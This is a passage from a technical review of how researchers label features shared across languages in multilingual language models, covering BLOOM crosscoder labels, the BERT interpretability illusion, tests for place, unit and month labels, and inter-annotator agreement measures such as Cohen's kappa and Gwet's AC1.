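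| 6997 | Proper nouns | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.64 |
| 15193 | Punctuation and brackets | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Spanish | 0.00 / 0.00 / 1.00 |

Only the labels "boss" and "consult" name something with its own dictionary entry. The others describe grammar, punctuation or spelling, as expected from a ranking based on verb agreement.

Five of the six unlabelled features matter almost exclusively at the last checkpoint, where only the punctuation feature has a label, even though Bayazit and colleagues say that features from early checkpoints are generally harder to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare two models and found that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things. A similar pattern could explain the missing labels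 here, but the researchers present their finding as preliminary and were not ranking features by effect.

The gaps make this list weak evidence that features stop being specific to one language. The feature for plural nouns already covers six languages at 6 billion tokens, and most of the late features can't be compared because nobody could say what they do. A separate crosscoder for the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens gives clearer evidence. Five of the six features specific to the earlier checkpoint fire mainly in one language, for example on the French conjunction "et". All five labelled features specific to the later checkpoint, including one for verbs of liking and loving, cover at least four languages.

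The language column needs careful reading. For feature 15288, the table in the main text lists French, Portuguese and Spanish, and the fuller table in the appendix adds English. Bayazit and colleagues list the languages that appeared among the top-activating sentences, but they do not say how many sentences a language needed to be included, so a single English sentence could account for the difference. For feature 10862, the sample words are the Chinese for "consult" and an Arabic word for "explain", but the column lists neither language. The label begins with "predicts", so the sample words are probably next tokens that the feature promotes, while the column shows the languages of the text it fires on.

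The two features that respond to "that" show why marking the exact token matters. Feature 15248 fires on the English word, and feature 12140 on "that", "who", Spanish "que" and an Arabic equivalent. The passage printed for 12140 is "predijo que los editores que prosperarán en el futuro" ("predicted that the publishers who will thrive in the future"). Only the second "que" is a relative pronoun. If the feature also fires strongly on the first, "words that introduce a clause" would be a better label.

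### What the "boss" label predicts

The sample words for feature 12525 are "chief", "jefe", "chefs", "chefe" and the Hindi "मुख्य", which Bayazit and colleagues translate as "boss". The printed passage is in Portuguese and begins "O chefe do departamento" ("the head of the department"). Several descriptions fit most or all of these examples.

| Description | Should fire on | Should not fire on |
|---|---|---|
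| A person in charge | "my boss", "the manager", French "le patron" | "the chief reason" |
| The head of an organisation | "head of the department" | "my boss is late" |
| First in rank or importance | "chief executive", "the chief reason" | "the chef salted the soup" |
| Words that look like "chef" | "the chef salted the soup" | "boss", "मुख्य" |
| Any occupation | "surgeon", "pilot" | "the chief reason" |

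The Hindi word looks nothing like "chef", so spelling can't be the whole explanation. The feature is also unlikely to represent occupations in general, because the examples should then include surgeons and pilots. In a different crosscoder, the researchers found one feature for occupations such as engineer and journalist and another for "boss".

Choosing among the other three descriptions is harder. "मुख्य" is normally an adjective meaning "main" or "chief", as in "मुख्य कारण", "main reason". This favours rank or importance over a person in charge, although the word may come from a title such as "मुख्यमंत्री", "chief minister". In the crosscoder for the last two checkpoints, a feature labelled "boss" promotes "de", "do" and "du", the words for "of", which gives some support to the head of an organisation. "Boss" is a reasonable shorthand, but "chief or head" fits the printed examples of feature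 12525 better. A few sentences like those in the table would probably be enough to decide.

Bayazit and colleagues say the feature probably shows up because the noun is common in their task data. This explains well why the feature ranked so highly, since a noun that recurs in the test sentences can push its feature up the ranking. It doesn't explain what the feature responds to, because the annotators read passages from ordinary pretraining text. The remark also suggests that the feature may have no special role in agreement. The "consult" feature probably shows up for a similar reason, since consultants also appear in the English sentences.

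The same task data could help test the label. French CLAMS sentences use "chef" for a boss, while English ones use "chef" for a cook and words such as "manager" and "executive" for a boss. A feature for people in charge should have a large effect in sentences with French "chef" or English "manager" and little effect in those with English "chef", whereas a feature for the spelling should have an effect in sentences with "chef" in either language. The published effects combine English and French, so they don't show which kind of feature this is.

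### Why Hindi shares so little

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the ranking separately for each language on MultiBLiMP, another set of agreement tests. The Hindi table has 18 features, and the 16 with labels all list Hindi as their only language. They include the locative marker "में" ("in"), the negation "नहीं", the conjunction "कि" ("that") and several verb endings. The English and French tables contain many features that fire in several languages, such as one for words like "also" and "then" and one for plural "you".

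The study reports that most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages comes from features for punctuation and brackets. The published tables don't show this. Only two features in the Hindi table, 2598 and 14020, also appear in the English or French table, and neither has a label. The researchers counted overlaps separately for agreement in number, person and gender, so the punctuation features may have ranked highly only in those counts.

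Hindi does share some features with other languages in BLOOM. Five of the 14 labelled features in the CLAMS list include Hindi among their languages, and three of them respond to plural nouns, proper nouns and bosses. The finding concerns the features with the largest effect on Hindi verb agreement, and a feature can fire on Hindi nouns without being one of them. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the finding is due to Hindi's more complex agreement rules, its different script and its small share of the training data. BLOOM was trained on all these languages at once, so the study can't separate the three explanations.

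### Where labels go wrong

Some labels are so broad that they fit almost any text. In the crosscoder for the two earliest BLOOM checkpoints, feature 14133 is labelled as detecting "nouns and verbs that convey key actions, entities, or ideas". Most English sentences consist largely of such words. To narrow the label, the annotator could list which nouns and verbs in the same passages do not activate the feature and look for how they differ from the ones that do.

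Other labels omit exceptions. The study's main text describes a Pythia feature that responds to the token "man", often as a noun but also in "manned aircraft". The appendix labels the same feature as just the singular noun "man". A reader of the appendix label would expect the feature not to fire on "manned", although the annotators knew that it does.

Annotators may also describe the wrong aspect of the text. Marks and colleagues noticed that their annotators often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as "plural nouns". When all the passages come from political news, both labels fit. Someone working on verb agreement may well make the opposite mistake and give a grammatical label to a feature that responds to a topic.

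Translation hides some distinctions. Hindi has a masculine possessive marker, "का", and a feminine one, "की", and both translate into English as "of" or "'s". BLOOM has a feature for each. An annotator with only the English translation would give both features the same label and might conclude that the crosscoder had learned a duplicate. Translation can also introduce a concept, as when "मुख्य" becomes "boss". A word-by-word gloss next to the original text avoids much of this, and a native speaker can catch some of the rest. But a speaker who sees only the finished label and the examples that support it is unlikely to notice what is missing.

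An uneven mix of languages in the examples can also mislead the annotator. The text used to train the BLOOM crosscoder was 35% English and 2% Hindi. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly in every language, and an annotator reads its 20 strongest passages from this text. On average, seven will be English and 0.4 will be Hindi. The chance of seeing no Hindi is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The annotator would then leave Hindi out of the language list, even though the feature fires as strongly in Hindi as in English. Collecting examples separately for each language prevents this.

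### The interpretability illusion

Researchers knew the danger of reading only the strongest activations before anyone applied SAEs to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among sentences from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. An annotator who saw only one of these collections would have had a convincing label that didn't fit the others.

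To see how common this was, the researchers looked at sets of ten sentences from four English text collections. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron, some contained those for a random direction in BERT's activation space, and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
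|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, although there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing sentences on similar subjects close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of neighbours ranks highest in each. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

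The annotators also contributed to the illusion. They found a pattern in random sentences in 19 of 58 individual judgements, about a third. The number of patterns found per set ranged from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another. These results are a strong reason to allow "no interpretation" as an answer and to mix in a few sets of random passages, so that researchers can see how often each annotator labels noise.

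A check on weaker activations gave less encouraging results. The researchers sorted the sentences in each collection into five bands by activation and tested whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions do seem to track the same thing across collections.

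These results do not apply directly to SAE features. BERT's neurons have a value for every sentence, while an SAE feature is zero on most tokens. The researchers also used one set of activations per sentence, so annotators could not see which word caused the activation. Still, their advice to test every interpretation on several collections of text matters even more in multilingual work, where each language may come with its own kind of text. If the English examples come from news and the Hindi ones from film reviews, a feature for dates might look like "election days" in English and "release dates" in Hindi. An annotator could mistake this for a difference between the languages, but reading Hindi news would show that the feature is active on election days there too.

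## Places, units, dates and the other concepts that labels name

If annotators labelled a few hundred randomly chosen shared features, they could count how many of the labels name places, units of measurement, dates, people or occupations. No published study seems to have done this. Published sets of hand labels each cover a handful of features, which the researchers chose for other reasons.

### The hand labels published so far

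Apart from the BLOOM labels by Bayazit and colleagues, two sources come closest to an inventory. Cohere Labs published four hand-checked labels for Tiny Aya. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes nine shared features in models that solve problems with numeric answers.

| Study | Model and layer | Languages | Features with hand labels | Labelled by | Places, units or dates |
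|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues | BLOOM-1B, middle layer | 7 | 14, of which 11 fire in several languages | The authors | 0 |
| Cohere Labs | Tiny Aya, layer 28 | 61 | 4 | A language model, with a check by the team | 0 |
| *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* | Four pairs of a model and a layer | 6 | 9 | The authors | 0 |

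None of the three gives an agreement figure for its labels. The zeros in the last column mostly reflect how the researchers chose the features.

None of the four labelled Tiny Aya features is shared across languages, so their labels give no evidence about shared concepts. The features respond to a Javanese relative pronoun, German pronouns and particles, Nepali verb endings and Thai script. The team shows only one shared feature, which fires on ordinal numbers in six scripts. "Ordinal number" is a plausible label, but "rank in a competition" and "day of the month" could fit many of the same passages. The team does not present its other labels as reliable. A language model wrote them in a single pass, and a feature it labelled as Japanese politeness fires most strongly on a Tamil token.

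The researchers selected the nine features from the problem-solving models at a single position, the token just before the answer. They kept features that were active there in at least four of the six languages, ranked them by the number of problems on which each one fired multiplied by its mean activation, and then read the text around the peaks. Six of the nine fire on full stops and colons where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Two fire on tokens that open a new step or change the format. The last fires on the word or punctuation mark that introduces the answer: "is" in English, "ist" in German, "es" in Spanish and a colon in Chinese. A feature for cities was unlikely to be selected at that position.

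In BLOOM, "boss" is the only label for a kind of person, and the proper-noun feature is the closest to a place feature. It should fire on "Paris", but also on surnames and company names. Even if the 11 shared BLOOM features had been a random sample with no place feature among them, place features could still make up as much as about 24% of all features, at the 95% confidence level. To estimate the share of a category that makes up 5% of features to within two percentage points, annotators would need to label about 450 randomly chosen features.

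There are single examples of the missing categories, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a place feature with evidence from six languages besides English. Studies that start from a concept also find shared features for it, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for grammar and *A Universal Vibe?* did for slang. But a search for one concept can't show how common it is compared with others.

### Seasons and weekdays in cross-layer transcoders

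The best evidence on dates comes from cross-layer transcoders, a tool related to sparse autoencoders. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) gave language models unfinished lists and sentences, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday" and "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", and traced which features led to the next word.

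Where an SAE rebuilds a layer's activations, a transcoder predicts what the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, will do with its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predictions for that layer and every later one:

z_ℓ = ReLU(W_enc^ℓ h_ℓ + b_enc^ℓ)

m̂_ℓ′ = Σ_{ℓ ≤ ℓ′} W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ′} z_ℓ + b_dec^ℓ′

Here h_ℓ is the input to the MLP in layer ℓ, z_ℓ holds the feature activations, and m̂_ℓ′ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ′. Each feature has one activation and a separate direction for each layer it writes to. The researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the next word. They draw the result as a graph and keep only the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the prediction.

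The researchers trained most of the models themselves, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The main ones have 12 layers, and English makes up between 20% and 90% of their training text. The researchers scored each feature by its entropy over the five languages, scaled between 0 and 1. A feature that fires equally often in two of the languages and never in the others scores ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43.

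Across the prompts tested, multilingual features clustered densely in the middle layers, while features in early and late layers belonged mostly to one language. This holds for all the training mixtures. A model trained without any English shows the same rise and fall in entropy, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. However, circuits for determiners (words like "the" and "a") stay mostly language-specific, and some features in the first layer already link words with the same meaning in different languages.

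This is a reason for labellers to look for weekdays and seasons in the middle layers, but the entropies don't show that the clusters there represent weekdays or seasons. A graph for "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday" can contain any feature that helps the model predict "Friday", including features for lists, commas and capital letters. Running the same analysis on "apples, pears, plums, cherries" would show which features belong to lists in general. The curve of entropy by layer doesn't help here either, because it weights each feature by how often it fires, so a rare weekday feature hardly affects it.

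The caption to the French, English and German graphs gives the season prompt as "Autumn, Winter, Fall, and Spring are the four", which names autumn twice and leaves out summer. This may be a slip in the caption. If the English prompt really had this wording, the French and German versions would have had to repeat a word or differ from the English, since neither language has a second everyday word for autumn.

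### Concepts shared between English and Mandarin

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, come closer to counting types of concept, though only very broad ones. They clustered the activations of individual tokens instead of using an SAE. Tokens with similar activations form a "concept", and each token can belong to several concepts to different degrees. For the bilingual part of the study, they built the clusters from English and Mandarin Wikipedia text together, then ran the models on 5,000 translation pairs from Tatoeba, a collection of mostly short sentences.

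For each sentence they add up the memberships of its tokens and scale them to sum to 1. The overlap between an English sentence and its translation is

shared mass = Σ_c min(p_en,c , p_zh,c)

where p_en,c is the share of concept c in the English sentence and p_zh,c its share in the Mandarin one. Suppose "She left in March." is 0.4 month, 0.3 full stop and 0.3 past tense, and its translation is 0.5 month, 0.3 full stop and 0.2 completed action. The shared mass is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. An unrelated Mandarin sentence that also has 0.3 for its full stop would still score 0.3. Specht and colleagues therefore shuffle the Mandarin sentences 200 times and subtract the average result.

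| Model | Translations | Shuffled sentences | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

Selecting features by whether they fire on both sentences of a pair can be misleading, as the shuffled column shows. In Qwen3-8B, 82% of the overlap between a sentence and its translation remains when a random sentence replaces the translation. These figures are averages over all layers. The excess over the shuffled overlap peaks at 0.10, in layer 8 of Qwen3-8B and layer 2 of Llama.

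A language model then sorted the shared concepts into four categories. "Semantic" concepts had a shared meaning, "syntactic" ones had shared grammar or surface form, "mixed" ones were both semantic and syntactic, and "unclear" ones had too little evidence to classify. Among the labelled concepts, semantic ones account for much of the excess in early layers, and their contribution falls towards the middle of the network. But much of the total excess comes from concepts without a label, and Specht and colleagues say they can't conclude that semantic concepts dominate overall.

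Applied to English text alone, the same method classifies 45.7% of concepts in Llama as semantic and 45.1% as syntactic. In Qwen3-8B, the figures are 39.8% and 53.2%. These percentages include every English cluster, even those with no counterpart in Mandarin, so they don't describe the make-up of shared concepts.

The selection rule probably also excludes many dates and places. A concept counts as shared only if it is active in both sentences of at least 2% of the pairs (100 of 5,000), and everyday sentences may not mention months or rivers that often. More than half of all tokens typically fall outside every cluster, so the counts also omit whatever the model represents at those tokens.

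Specht and colleagues find the strongest semantic sharing early in the network, while Harrasse and colleagues find the most multilingual features in the middle. The studies used different models and units of analysis, and Harrasse and colleagues' entropy measure does not subtract what unrelated sentences have in common. It is hard to say which result would apply to SAE features for places or dates.

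### Models that learned one language each

A numeral feature may appear in a multilingual model because the same digits occurred in its training data for every language. To rule out this explanation, Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose in *Linguistic Universals* to train a separate SAE on each of several monolingual models, and then look for features that correspond across them.

The procedure runs each model on the same FLORES sentences, in that model's language. For every pair of features from two models, it computes the correlation between their activations over the sentences, then pairs the features off to maximize the total correlation. Linking these pairs across many languages gives clusters of features. A cluster counts as universal if it includes at least a chosen share of the languages, with suggested thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

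Zhou and Salhan expected features for punctuation, numerals and structural delimiters, such as brackets, to recur in every model. Their proposal reports no results, so this is a guess about which categories an inventory would contain. The guess is also weaker for numerals, because nearly all translations of a sentence containing "1998" keep those digits. Although separately trained models cannot share a feature, a feature for those four digits in the French model would correlate with its English counterpart just as well as a feature for years would.

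A follow-up, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), compares the models' whole activations without using SAEs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the final-layer activations of models for nine languages average 0.78 on translations of the same sentence and 0.17 on shuffled sentences. For individual words, the averages are 0.38 on translations and 0.03 on shuffled pairs. The lower similarity between translated words matters for labelling, because a label like "month" is about words.

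They also used questions about capital cities to test whether this similarity is usable. They fitted a rotation that maps the English model's activations onto the German model's, using parallel sentences. They then took the English model's activation on one question, rotated it and inserted it into the German model as it answered another. The German model usually switched to the capital that the English question asked for. The pattern held for five target languages. So models trained on no shared text can represent capitals similarly enough for one to use the other's activations. But the experiment moves a whole activation at once, so it can't show whether an SAE would find a feature for capitals in either model.

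### When a feature follows the spelling

A labeller would most expect languages to share the categories of places, units and dates, which are also the most likely to be written the same way across languages. "Paris", "km" and "2024" are the same in English, French, German and Indonesian. A feature that responds to the letters "km" fires in all four languages, and its top-activating examples would support the label "unit of length" in each.

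Older language software relied on text that looks similar across languages. *Exploiting multilingual nomenclatures and language-independent text features as an interlingua*, a paper about linking related documents in different languages, uses dates, currency expressions, numbers and names because a program can convert them to the same form whatever the language. It also uses words that English and German spell alike, such as "finger", "arm" and "computer". These all help to match documents, but they can also make a feature for a string of characters look like a feature for a concept.

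Changing the script is the simplest check. "Paris" is "Париж" in Russian, "巴黎" in Chinese and "파리" in Korean. The Korean word also means the insect "fly", so a Korean sentence about flies in a kitchen makes a good counterexample. Names can also differ within the Latin alphabet. Germany is "Allemagne" in French, "Niemcy" in Polish and "Saksa" in Finnish, so a feature that fires on all three is not responding to the spelling. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so the script can also be changed within one language, as with "kilometar" and "километар".

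Years are harder, because most languages use the same digits, but testing dates from other calendars helps. The year 2024 is 2567 in Thailand, and in Japan it is also "令和6年", the sixth year of the Reiwa era. A feature that fires on both "2024" and "令和6年" may represent the year. If a feature fires on "2024 screws" but not on the Japanese date, "the digits 2024" is the better label.

Researchers can mistake a shared spelling for a deeper link between words that differ in meaning. Harrasse and colleagues report that Arabic features connect "qalb" ("heart") with an older sense of change or transformation, and they take this as a sign that the model has recovered the word's history. But in Arabic script, "heart" and "turning over" are both spelled "قلب", and related words such as "انقلاب" ("overthrow") contain the same letters. A feature for those letters would connect the words even if the model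 represented nothing about their history.

The feature that introduces answers in the problem-solving models raises a similar question. The researchers say it responds to a word's role in the sentence, not its form. The Chinese colon is evidence for this, but "is", "ist" and the Spanish "es" look rather alike, so the feature could be responding to their form. If the label is right, the feature should not fire on the German word "es", which means "it".

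### Testing a unit label

The following test, invented for illustration, uses a feature whose strongest English examples are all distances such as "12 km". The table shows where the feature should fire under each of four labels.

| Text | "The string km" | "Unit of length" | "Any unit" | "Word after a number" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 kilometre | no | yes | yes | yes |
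| 1 километр | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 公里 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 kg | no | no | yes | yes |
| 12 apples | no | no | no | yes |
| kilometres of empty beach | no | yes | yes | no |

The first row doesn't help an annotator choose between the labels, although it is the kind of example annotators see most. If the feature fires on "kilometre" in any of the three scripts, that rules out the string as the label. Whether it fires on "kg" distinguishes length from units in general, and whether it fires on the apples distinguishes units from anything that people count.

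Every length in the table is in kilometres, so the label "kilometre" fits the same rows as "unit of length". Adding "1 mile" and "1 metre" would distinguish the two. An annotator who can read Chinese might also add "家里" ("at home"), which ends in the same character as "公里" ("kilometre"), because a feature for that character would fire on both.

Real activations are rarely just on or off. Suppose the feature has an activation of 7.2 on "km", 6.8 on "kilometre", 6.5 on "公里", 0.9 on "километр" and zero on "kg" and the apples. The label "unit of length" fits all of these except the Russian activation. Before adding "except in Russian" to the label, the annotator should check how the tokenizer splits the word. If it splits "километр" into three pieces, the feature may fire only on the last one, and an annotator who checked only the first would miss it. It is safest to record the highest activation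 anywhere in the word and which piece has it.

### Testing a month label

This second test, also constructed, includes separate labels for the spelling, for March, for months in general and for anything that helps to show when something happens.

| Text | "Starts with the letters mar" | "The month of March" | "Any month" | "Any part of a date" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in March | yes | yes | yes | yes |
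| im März (German) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 марта (Russian, "5 March") | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 三月 (Chinese, "March") | no | yes | yes | yes |
| en mars (French, the month) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| la planète Mars (French, the planet) | yes | no | no | no |
| 03/12 | no | only if it means 12 March | yes | yes |
| im August (German) | no | no | yes | yes |
| on Tuesday | no | no | no | yes |

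Capitalization confounds the comparison between the two French rows in the table. French normally writes the month with a small letter and the planet with a capital, so "mars" and "Mars" are usually different tokens, and a feature that has merely learned the token "mars" would pass. To avoid this, the annotator can use a calendar heading such as "Janvier, Février, Mars", where the month also has a capital. The earlier months give the model context for reading "Mars" as a month, which it lacks at the first word of "Mars a été pluvieux" ("March was rainy").

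"三月" means March and is written with the characters for "three" and "month". Adding "个" between them gives "三个月", which means a period of three months. A feature for months of the year should fire on "三月" but not on "三个月". If it fires on "三" in both, it may be a feature for the number three.

The date "03/12" is the hardest case. It means 12 March to most Americans and 3 December to most Europeans, so a feature for March should fire on it only under the American reading. The text before it has to make clear which reading applies, for example by mentioning an office in Chicago or one in Lyon. The month is "03" in the American reading and "12" in the European one. When the model processes "03", it may not yet have enough context to identify a date, so a feature's failure to fire there is weak evidence against the label. A full date such as "2024-03-12" is a fairer test because the year comes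 first.

### How fine the categories should be

Even when the labels are correct, an inventory depends on how someone groups them. "Paris", for example, is a capital, a city, a place and a proper noun. In an invented set of 20 shared features, ten respond to grammar or punctuation, and the other ten are labelled "Paris", "capital cities", "cities", "countries", "rivers", "surnames", "companies", "month names", "years" and "units of length".

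| Category reported | Features counted | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Paris, capital cities | 10% |
| City | The same, plus cities | 15% |
| Place | The same, plus countries and rivers | 25% |
| Proper noun | The same, plus surnames and companies | 35% |
| Proper noun, with months | The same, plus month names | 40% |

All five rows describe the same features, so the same data could support a headline that a tenth of shared features name capitals or one that two fifths name proper nouns.

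The last row shows that a category may not mean the same thing in every language. In English, "March" is a proper noun and takes a capital letter. Months are lowercase in French and Russian, so French and Russian speakers might well put the same feature under common nouns. For multilingual work, "month" and "place" are safer categories than "proper noun" because they depend less on one language's spelling rules.

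Narrower categories need more evidence. Berlin, Paris and Tokyo are all capitals, so a feature that fires on them fits "capital city" and "city" equally well. The annotator has to test the feature on large cities that are not capitals, such as Sydney, Istanbul and New York. Without such tests, the evidence supports only "city".

Some labels fit more than one branch. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies features of whole English sentences. One feature, called "Disaster Impact", covers descriptions of severe damage or of the places a storm hit hardest. One annotator might file it under events and another under places. Specht and colleagues have a concept called "Name beginnings", which could count as a kind of name or a kind of spelling.

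Percentages also depend on the denominator. The single proper-noun feature is 5% of the 20 features that Bayazit and colleagues selected in BLOOM, 7% of the 14 they could label and 9% of the 11 that are shared. An inventory that leaves out unlabelled features will overstate the share of every category, especially those that are easy to recognise.

Feature splitting can also change the proportions. In the invented set, a larger autoencoder might split "Paris" into four features, for the city's government, tourist sights, football club and fashion shows. If nothing else splits, places rise from 5 of 20 features (25%) to 8 of 23 (35%). Weighting each feature by how often it fires would largely undo this, because the four new features together fire about as often as the old one did. But this weighting would also make the features for commas and full stops outweigh every place, unit and date in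 the list.

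## Agreement between annotators

An inventory of shared features depends on who writes the labels and how they are grouped. If one annotator labels a feature "month names" and another labels it "dates", at least one label is too narrow or too broad, and the problem would not be visible in a single annotator's list. Few studies have two people label the same SAE features independently, and none seems to have done so for features shared across languages.

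### What annotators can agree on

| What each annotator records | Example | How to compare two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| A category from a fixed list | "Place" | Same category or not |
| A yes/no judgement | "These examples share a concept" | Same answer or not |
| A score | 4 out of 5 for coherence | Distance between the scores |
| A free-text description | "Names of months" | A matching rule or a third judge |

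Free-text descriptions are the hardest to compare. Exact string matching would treat "months" and "names of months" as different, and counting shared words would make "month names" and "street names" look similar. A third person can judge whether two descriptions match, but needs a rule for partial matches such as "month names" and "dates". A second judge would have to apply the same rule to test whether it is reliable.

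Agreement can also be measured by having people read a label and predict which new passages the feature should fire on, then comparing the yes/no answers. In *C2R* (2026), which proposes a training method for SAEs, three people wrote explanations for 30 features of Gemma 2 2B and made 450 such predictions each. They agreed with the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with each other.

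When annotators choose from a fixed list of categories, their measured agreement depends partly on the length of the list. Suppose two annotators use "capital", "other city", "month" and "year" equally often. They always agree on whether a feature is about a place or a date, but they choose the same narrower category only 60% of the time. Merging the four categories into "place" and "date" would raise their agreement to 100% without any change in their judgements.

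### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

Percent agreement, written p_o, is the share of features on which two annotators give the same answer. It can be high by chance if one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e = Σ_k a_k b_k

Here a_k and b_k are the shares of features to which annotators A and B give answer k, and p_e is how often they would be expected to agree if each answered independently and at random in these proportions. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when their rate of agreement equals p_e.

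In this invented example, two annotators decide whether each of 100 features responds to a shared concept.

| | B: shared concept | B: no shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| A: shared concept | 90 | 4 |
| A: no shared concept | 4 | 2 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 features, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.92. Each annotator uses the label "shared concept" 94 times, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.94² + 0.06², or about 0.887. Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), which is 0.033 / 0.113, or about 0.29.

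Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement:

p_e = Σ_k π_k (1 − π_k) / (q − 1)

where π_k is the average of a_k and b_k, and q is the number of possible answers. In the example, p_e is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.113, and AC1 is 0.807 / 0.887, or about 0.91.

Kappa and AC1 differ because they assume different things about guessing. Kappa compares the annotators' agreement with that of two people who ignored the features and each said "shared concept" 94% of the time. Those two would agree on about 89 features, so by this measure agreeing on 92 is only slightly better than chance. AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on features they find hard, and takes a lopsided split to mean that there are few of these. Here it estimates that guessing affects about 23 features and produces agreement on half of them.

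Kappa is also easy to read in terms of disagreement. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), a study of people annotating sentence structure, writes the formula as

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

The annotators in the example disagree on 8 features, while chance would produce about 11.3 disagreements. They disagree about 71% as often as chance predicts, so kappa is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

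The 0.91 figure is a fair guide to whether a second annotator would usually repeat a judgement. The kappa of 0.29 is a better guide to whether annotators can tell features with a shared concept from features without one. Of the ten features that at least one annotator rejected, both rejected only two. Kappa is also imprecise here because it depends so much on those few rejections, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.65.

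If the annotators had agreed on yes for 46 features, agreed on no for 46 and disagreed on the same eight, both statistics would be 0.84. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate either one. It also helps prevent confusion over what "kappa" means. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, for example, sets chance agreement for its fullest set of labels at 1/200, apparently by treating every label as equally likely. For the example in the table, the same rule would give p_e = 0.5 and a "kappa" of 0.84 instead of 0.29.

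Rare labels often produce a low kappa. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two people tagged the kinds of reasoning in test questions. For one tag that both used very rarely, they agreed in 98.99% of cases, but kappa was close to zero. The label "unit of length" could easily have the same problem in an inventory of shared features.

The choice of sample can also raise kappa. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.83 between a language model and a rule that classifies features. For each layer, the sample contained 1,000 features that passed all three of the rule's criteria and 1,000 that failed all three. This makes the two answers equally common and leaves out the borderline features, where disagreement is most likely.

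### More than two annotators, and scores

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several annotators. For feature i and m annotators, let n_ik be the number who choose answer k. The share of pairs of annotators who agree on that feature is

P_i = Σ_k n_ik (n_ik − 1) / (m (m − 1))

With three annotators, P_i is 1 if all three agree, 1/3 if only two agree, and 0 if all three differ. The average of P_i over all features replaces p_o, and p_e is Σ_k π_k², where π_k is the share of all answers that are k. The formula is otherwise the same as Cohen's.

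A measure of agreement on scores should treat 4 and 5 as closer than 1 and 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa does this by weighting each disagreement by the squared difference between the scores, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used several of these measures on the same features in *From Input to Output*. A language model had written interpretations of features in Gemma 2 2B, describing what text activates each feature, which words it promotes and how the two are connected. Two researchers from the team rated 40 of these interpretations from 1 to 5 for plausibility, without seeing each other's ratings or the system's own scores. They also classified each connection as "equivalent" (the text and the promoted words express the same concept), "shift" (they express different but related concepts) or "break" (there is no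 clear relation).

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (quadratic-weighted) |
| Plausibility of at least 4 | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Equivalent, shift or break | 70.0% | 0.576 |

The researchers found it easier to agree that an interpretation was plausible than to agree on what kind of connection it described. Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement is lenient on a five-point scale, since two people choosing scores at random would agree 52% of the time.

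The last row contains more information than it seems to. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ)

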